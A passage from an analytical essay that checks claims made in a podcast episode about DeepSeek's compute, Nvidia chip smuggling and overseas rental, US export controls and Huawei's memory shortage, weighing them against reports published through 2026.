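Patel called the H20 good for inference but not for training. That is correct for pre-training, but the distinction is weaker for reasoning models, which learn by generating multiple attempts at each question. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generating these attempts a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning, and H20s could do this part of the training.

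### DeepSeek's crowded servers

Patel said a lack of GPUs had led DeepSeek to stop accepting new registrations, and that users whose requests got through received fewer than five tokens per second for the same reason (02:14:01, 03:24:28). At that speed, a 10,000-token chain of reasoning takes more than half an hour.

At $2 an hour per chip, the $87,072 in rent that DeepSeek reported for one day of serving customers would pay for roughly 1,800 H800s running around the clock. That is nearly as many as the 2,048 that trained V3, but less than 4 per cent of the 50,000 chips that Patel's firm believed DeepSeek and its parent fund could use. If that estimate is right, DeepSeek had many more chips and chose to use them for something else.

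Zhao and colleagues wrote that their network could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" had kept it to just over two thousand. This supports the idea that the rules held DeepSeek back. However, the paper describes only one cluster, and a company that had smuggled chips would probably not mention them in a paper.

*DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025), published five months after the episode, found DeepSeek's service open but still slow. Users waited many seconds for the first token, then received about 25 per second. DeepSeek also limited each conversation to 64,000 tokens, one of the smallest limits among the main providers. Microsoft charged 2.5 times as much for R1 but started answering 25 seconds sooner. Use of R1 and V3 on other companies' servers had grown almost 20-fold since R1's release, while DeepSeek's own share of the models' total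 use fell every month.

DeepSeek saved chips by packing large numbers of users into each batch, which lowers the cost per token but makes everyone wait longer. Zhou and colleagues called this "an active decision" by a company that wanted its chips for research. Their explanation differed from Patel's in February, although they also wrote that export controls had limited China's ability to serve models at scale. Slow service doesn't prove that a company is barred from buying chips. In the same article, they reported that Anthropic, which can buy any Nvidia chip, had let Claude 4 Sonnet's output speed drop by 40 per cent because it was short of computing power.

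DeepSeek sends data between experts over InfiniBand when it serves users, so the H800's slower NVLink was not the cause either. Zhao and colleagues calculated that the InfiniBand network alone limits V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user, even if everything else were ideal. On Nvidia's newer GB200 system, which links 72 GPUs at much higher speed, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200. Interconnect therefore matters for reasoning too, at least in a model whose experts are spread across many chips.

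### A million legal chips and the smuggled ones

At 03:22:30, Patel estimated that China legally received about a million H20s in 2024, and that middlemen diverted another 200,000 to 300,000 restricted GPUs to the country.

The H20 figure fits later evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or 220,000 H100-equivalents, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and Washington's restrictions on it in April 2025. H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit computing speed, by which one H20 equals about 0.15 of an H100. The total is therefore nearly 1.5 million H20s in a little more than a year.

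By the same measure, a million H20s equal only 150,000 H100s. If Patel's diverted chips had all been H100s, they would have given China more computing speed than that year's legal H20s, but the H20s would have supplied four to six times as much memory.

Patel published no method for his estimate of diverted chips, and later researchers made somewhat lower estimates. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from news reports of individual deals. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's median for that year is 169,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 66,000 to 440,000. Patel's range is above both medians but well within both uncertainty ranges. The CNAS and Epoch AI estimates are not fully independent,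 because Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model. Neither estimate shows that any smuggled chips went to DeepSeek.

Epoch AI thinks smuggling grew in 2025, to about 280,000 chips, many of them newer and faster than the H100. Its median estimate for all chips smuggled through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's AI computing power, but the interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The main unknown is how much smuggling went undetected.

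Lambert suggested at 03:22:10 that as GPU smuggling grows from $1 billion to $10 billion, the economic activity becomes too obvious to hide. Patel agreed that nobody could smuggle $10 billion worth of GPUs.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia GPUs to China, Fortune (2026) reported. The prosecutors did not accuse the company. The Justice Department said servers worth more than half a billion dollars had gone to China between April and mid-May 2025, according to Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters. Other US cases are far smaller, such as a plea deal involving the company Hao Global that covers 1,776 H100s.

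Trade statistics also suggest this. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

So Lambert was right that smuggling on this scale leaves traces, but the traces weren't enough to stop it in time. The known allegations total about 280,000 H100-equivalents, at roughly $17,000 each in the largest cases. At that price, Epoch AI's median estimate of the total would be worth about $11 billion over two years, which is more than Patel thought possible, but its low estimate would be worth about $5 billion.

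Nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases, and no court has ruled on either. One is the Supermicro indictment. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported Nvidia hardware worth $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported about 50,000 more GPUs than Nvidia could count at its sites, but this does not establish that those GPUs went to China.

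### Chips that never entered China

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Patel said at 03:19:47 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had more than 500,000 GPUs, most of them rented from Oracle, Google and smaller cloud companies. He said ByteDance used them mainly to recommend videos. He called the company "arguably" China's largest smuggler, but added that such rentals had been completely legal.

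He believed that the AI diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department later dropped, had just closed most of this route. In April 2026 Epoch AI still described overseas rental as generally permitted, subject to sanctions and limits on use. Renting also lets a company train models abroad and bring home only the results. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and planned to take the models back to China.

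Estimates of smuggling leave these chips out, and no public count confirms Patel's figure for ByteDance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two analysts' estimates of the computing power available to China. One counted chips and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and the other estimated demand and got 2.8 million. The first figure includes Western cloud services. Epoch AI's total without them is about 2 million. The two organisations' methods differ in other ways, but the gap is large enough to include a rented fleet of about the size Patel described.

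## Whether export controls help or harm the United States over time

Export controls leave China with less computing power today, but they also give it a stronger reason to build a chip industry that needs no American suppliers. Whether they help the United States therefore depends largely on how soon AI becomes powerful. If that happens within a few years, China's temporary shortage of chips could decide which country develops powerful AI first. If it takes decades, China has time to catch up, and American companies will have given up a huge market for little benefit.

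### What the controls are supposed to achieve

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most ambitious case for controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, shortly before the episode. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars to build, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips too, both countries would have such systems, and he feared that China would pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have these systems, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, that temporary lead might become lasting.

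Amodei denied that DeepSeek had proved the controls a failure. He wrote that they were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He said the aim was to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that China should still share in the medical and scientific benefits of AI. He also wanted Washington to ban the H20. He runs a company that competes with DeepSeek and would gain if its rivals ran short of chips.

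Lambert found the essay "very abstract" when Fridman summarised it. He said at 01:02:02 that China would be able to train good models in almost any future, since a focused team had just done it with about 2,000 GPUs, but that export controls can limit how much AI China runs. His example was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that had recently done very well on the ARC-AGI abstract puzzles. It made about 1,000 attempts at each puzzle, at a cost of $5 to $20. A country short of chips could build such a model but be unable to offer it to many people.

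This goal is more modest than Amodei's and easier to reach. It does not depend on a forecast of superhuman AI, and smuggling in enough chips for one training run does not defeat it. Patel agreed that a trained model does "effectively nothing" until someone deploys it, and that deployment takes far more chips than training.

Patel's view of the controls depended on how soon AI would transform society. At 01:18:56 he said that if the economy keeps changing at the pace of the past 20 years, the controls are "absolutely guaranteeing" that China will win in the long term. He thought they made sense only if AI transformed society first, within a period he put at five years and then at ten. He expected that it would, and he did not oppose the controls.

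Lambert described most of the steps by which China would win (01:21:52). Nvidia loses its Chinese customers, and so does TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips and most of the world's other advanced ones. Both then have less money for the next generation of factories. Meanwhile, China invests heavily in its own industry until it can make more good chips than anyone else. It then sells them worldwide, perhaps at subsidised prices.

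Patel also said that power plants, transmission lines and transformers limit how fast American companies can build data centres, while China adds power "like clockwork" and has steel mills as large as the entire American steel industry. Stargate, the data centre that OpenAI had just announced, would draw two gigawatts when finished, less than the largest Chinese industrial sites use. In his account, only a lack of chips keeps China from building the world's largest data centre whenever it chooses.

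He also said that, as a side effect of being locked out of the most advanced manufacturing, China had sped up its production of older kinds of chips in case Washington cut those off next. These chips manage batteries, engines and keyboards. He put Chinese chip subsidies at about $200 billion a year, without giving a source, compared with about $50 billion over roughly six years from the American CHIPS Act.

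The step about lost sales is the weakest for now, because it matters only if Nvidia has chips that it can't sell elsewhere. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that new American rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, answered that the backlog of orders for newer chips would make up for the loss. She had reason to reassure investors, but a company with a long queue of customers does lose little by turning some away. If demand elsewhere weakens, the Chinese market will matter much more.

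### The case that controls backfire

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued against the controls for years. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not Dylan Patel) that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. Huang had an interest in selling chips, but people without one have made a similar case. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a think-tank commentary from the week of the stock market panic, argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress because its engineers were learning to do more with less. It also argued that overly broad rules cost American companies sales and do little for American leadership.

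Amodei answered that scarcity had not been the main cause of DeepSeek's inventions. He thought that the company had only two to three times fewer chips than the big American laboratories, and that its engineers were very good. But he took the number of chips from SemiAnalysis's thinly sourced estimate. His stronger argument is that DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can use them on many more chips. Both sides then become more efficient, and the American companies keep their advantage in chips.

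The controls also did not create China's wish for independence. Patel mentioned that a Chinese plan from 2015, seven years before the first controls on AI chips, set a target of making 80 per cent of the country's semiconductors at home by 2025. He said China was going to miss that target. The controls have surely added urgency and money since then, but it is hard to believe that China would have stayed content to depend on Nvidia without them.

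### How much time is there?

Lambert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2030 or slightly later. The heads of AI companies had for some time been promising it within two years. He took Amodei seriously but added a few years to allow for the incentives of someone in that job. Fridman also said after 2030. Patel thought a system some people would call AGI might exist in 2027 or 2028, but that hard tasks would cost thousands or even hundreds of thousands of dollars each in GPU time, and that there would not be enough chips or power to change the whole economy at once.

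If Patel is right about the cost, Lambert's argument for controls gets stronger. Two countries could have equally good models, and the one with more chips would get far more work out of them.

AI could change a society a great deal before it automates everything, and Patel never said how much change would justify the controls. Two people could therefore accept his argument and agree on every forecast, but still disagree about the policy.

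### Taiwan

Fridman asked whether the controls might push China into military action against Taiwan. Patel called this "the big risk" (01:28:15). The less access China has to the best chips, the less it loses if a war or a blockade stops everyone from getting them.

Lambert replied that the Chinese economy depends on exports, many of which go to the United States. Patel added that the Americans would close the Strait of Malacca and cut off China's imports of raw materials. So the controls remove one of China's reasons to leave Taiwan alone, but the rest of its foreign trade still gives it a strong reason to do so. Neither guest gave a probability of war, and Patel said that he was "not quite a geopolitical person".

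The United States would suffer badly too. Patel said nobody can buy a car, a fridge or a server without TSMC chips in it. TSMC had placed about a fifth of its capacity for five-nanometre chips, one of the more advanced generations, in the United States, but its engineers develop each new process in Hsinchu, Taiwan. Without them, he said, the Arizona factory would stop producing within a year or two. He thought full American self-sufficiency would take a decade and a trillion dollars. On that estimate, the United States will depend on peace around Taiwan until at least the mid-2030s.

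### What Washington and Beijing did next

Patel said at 01:57:10 that Nvidia had just cancelled its H20 orders for 2025, about two million chips, and he inferred that the company expected new restrictions. The US government imposed them in April 2025, but in July it agreed to license the chip again.

He was less accurate about the AI diffusion rule, which he thought the Trump administration would keep and perhaps strengthen. The Commerce Department dropped the rule within months but didn't formally remove most of it until November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

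Washington then loosened its export controls further by letting Nvidia sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20. Under the arrangement, which Huang and President Trump worked out in 2025, the chips would pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff.

Few H200s reached China. *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of the chips to China. This time the main obstacle was Beijing, which did not let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, until August, and then only case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000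 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H100-generation chips to China in the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). It then stopped, and Kress told analysts in November that the company's forecast included no more such sales.

Washington did roughly what Huang had asked, and Beijing refused most of the chips anyway, which is awkward for his argument. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted by Technopolis News, said the Chinese government would rather create demand for its own chip industry. Huang could reply that Beijing had learned from years of restrictions not to rely on American suppliers. Either way, the United States could no longer win the market back just by lifting its controls.

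Chinese buyers were keener on Nvidia's chips than their government was. *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and company filings. Reuters found projects worth more than 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) designed around Nvidia's restricted chips. Some of the projects were at universities and ventures backed by local governments. The total includes buildings, power systems and plans that may never be carried out, so it is evidence of demand but only weak evidence of how many chips reached China.

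In November 2026 Washington also acted to limit overseas rental, which Patel had wrongly believed was already blocked. BIS (2026), the bureau behind the chip rules, said it wanted to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a total computing score of 12 million (about 760 H100s), on the same scale as the 4,800 limit for a single chip.

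The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold had 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except those to qualifying American-owned buyers. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which Patel says are ByteDance's main use for its rented chips.

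### Huawei's shortage of memory

Patel's slow scenario depends on a Chinese company that can replace Nvidia, and Huawei is the obvious candidate. He recalled that Huawei's Ascend 910 was the first AI chip made with a seven-nanometre process, ahead of Google's and Nvidia's, and did very well on an industry benchmark. The first Trump administration then cut Huawei off from TSMC, which he said set the company back several years.

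Huawei now relies on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025) estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. If all that capacity went to Huawei, it would yield tens of millions of Ascend processors a year. But SMIC is slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished chip, compared with three months for a similar product at TSMC.

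The tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and that reasoning models depend on. Washington restricted sales of newer kinds to China in December 2024. In the month between the announcement of the restrictions and when they took effect, Samsung alone reportedly shipped seven million stacks, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, which summarises SemiAnalysis's figures. China's stockpile reached 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips at eight stacks each. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce only about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

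Seven months after the episode, analysts at Patel's firm wanted tighter controls on memory and recommended that Washington put CXMT on its sanctions list as well.

Later reports agree that the shortage was real. In September 2026 Huawei quoted customers more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its new Ascend 950DT card, up 20 to 50 per cent from two months earlier, because memory had become so expensive. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports similar increases at three smaller rivals. Huawei has started to ship its own HBM without naming the manufacturer, but Downing found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) that no Chinese maker was producing it in volume yet. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes an upcoming design with data connections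 twice as dense as those in the Korean companies' current products, but a new design does not solve the manufacturing problem.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With Chinese memory alone, the figure could stay around 1 per cent through 2028. Huawei can't meet demand at home and its prices are rising, so the cheap Chinese chips that Lambert imagined are unlikely to flood the world market soon.

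The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller than the gap in their chip production. Amodei judged in January 2025 that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and at the end of 2026 the best Chinese models were still only some months behind. Imported and rented chips partly explain this. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which Washington has never allowed into China, though it does not say what the signs are. An export lawyer it quotes thought the training might have taken place in data centres abroad. If so, the November 2026 rule could hurt Chinese developers more than the ban on shipments did.

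So far events fit Lambert's argument best, because China kept training strong models while its chip makers ran short of memory. Amodei's hope of keeping China below "millions of chips" looks doubtful, since estimates already put the country's total at two million H100-equivalents or more, though these are spread among many owners. Patel's warning is harder to judge because it covers the ten years to 2035. Epoch AI expects China's memory shortage to ease by 2030, with Huawei's chips still three to four years behind Nvidia's. Even if China is far behind in 2030, Patel could still turn out to be right.
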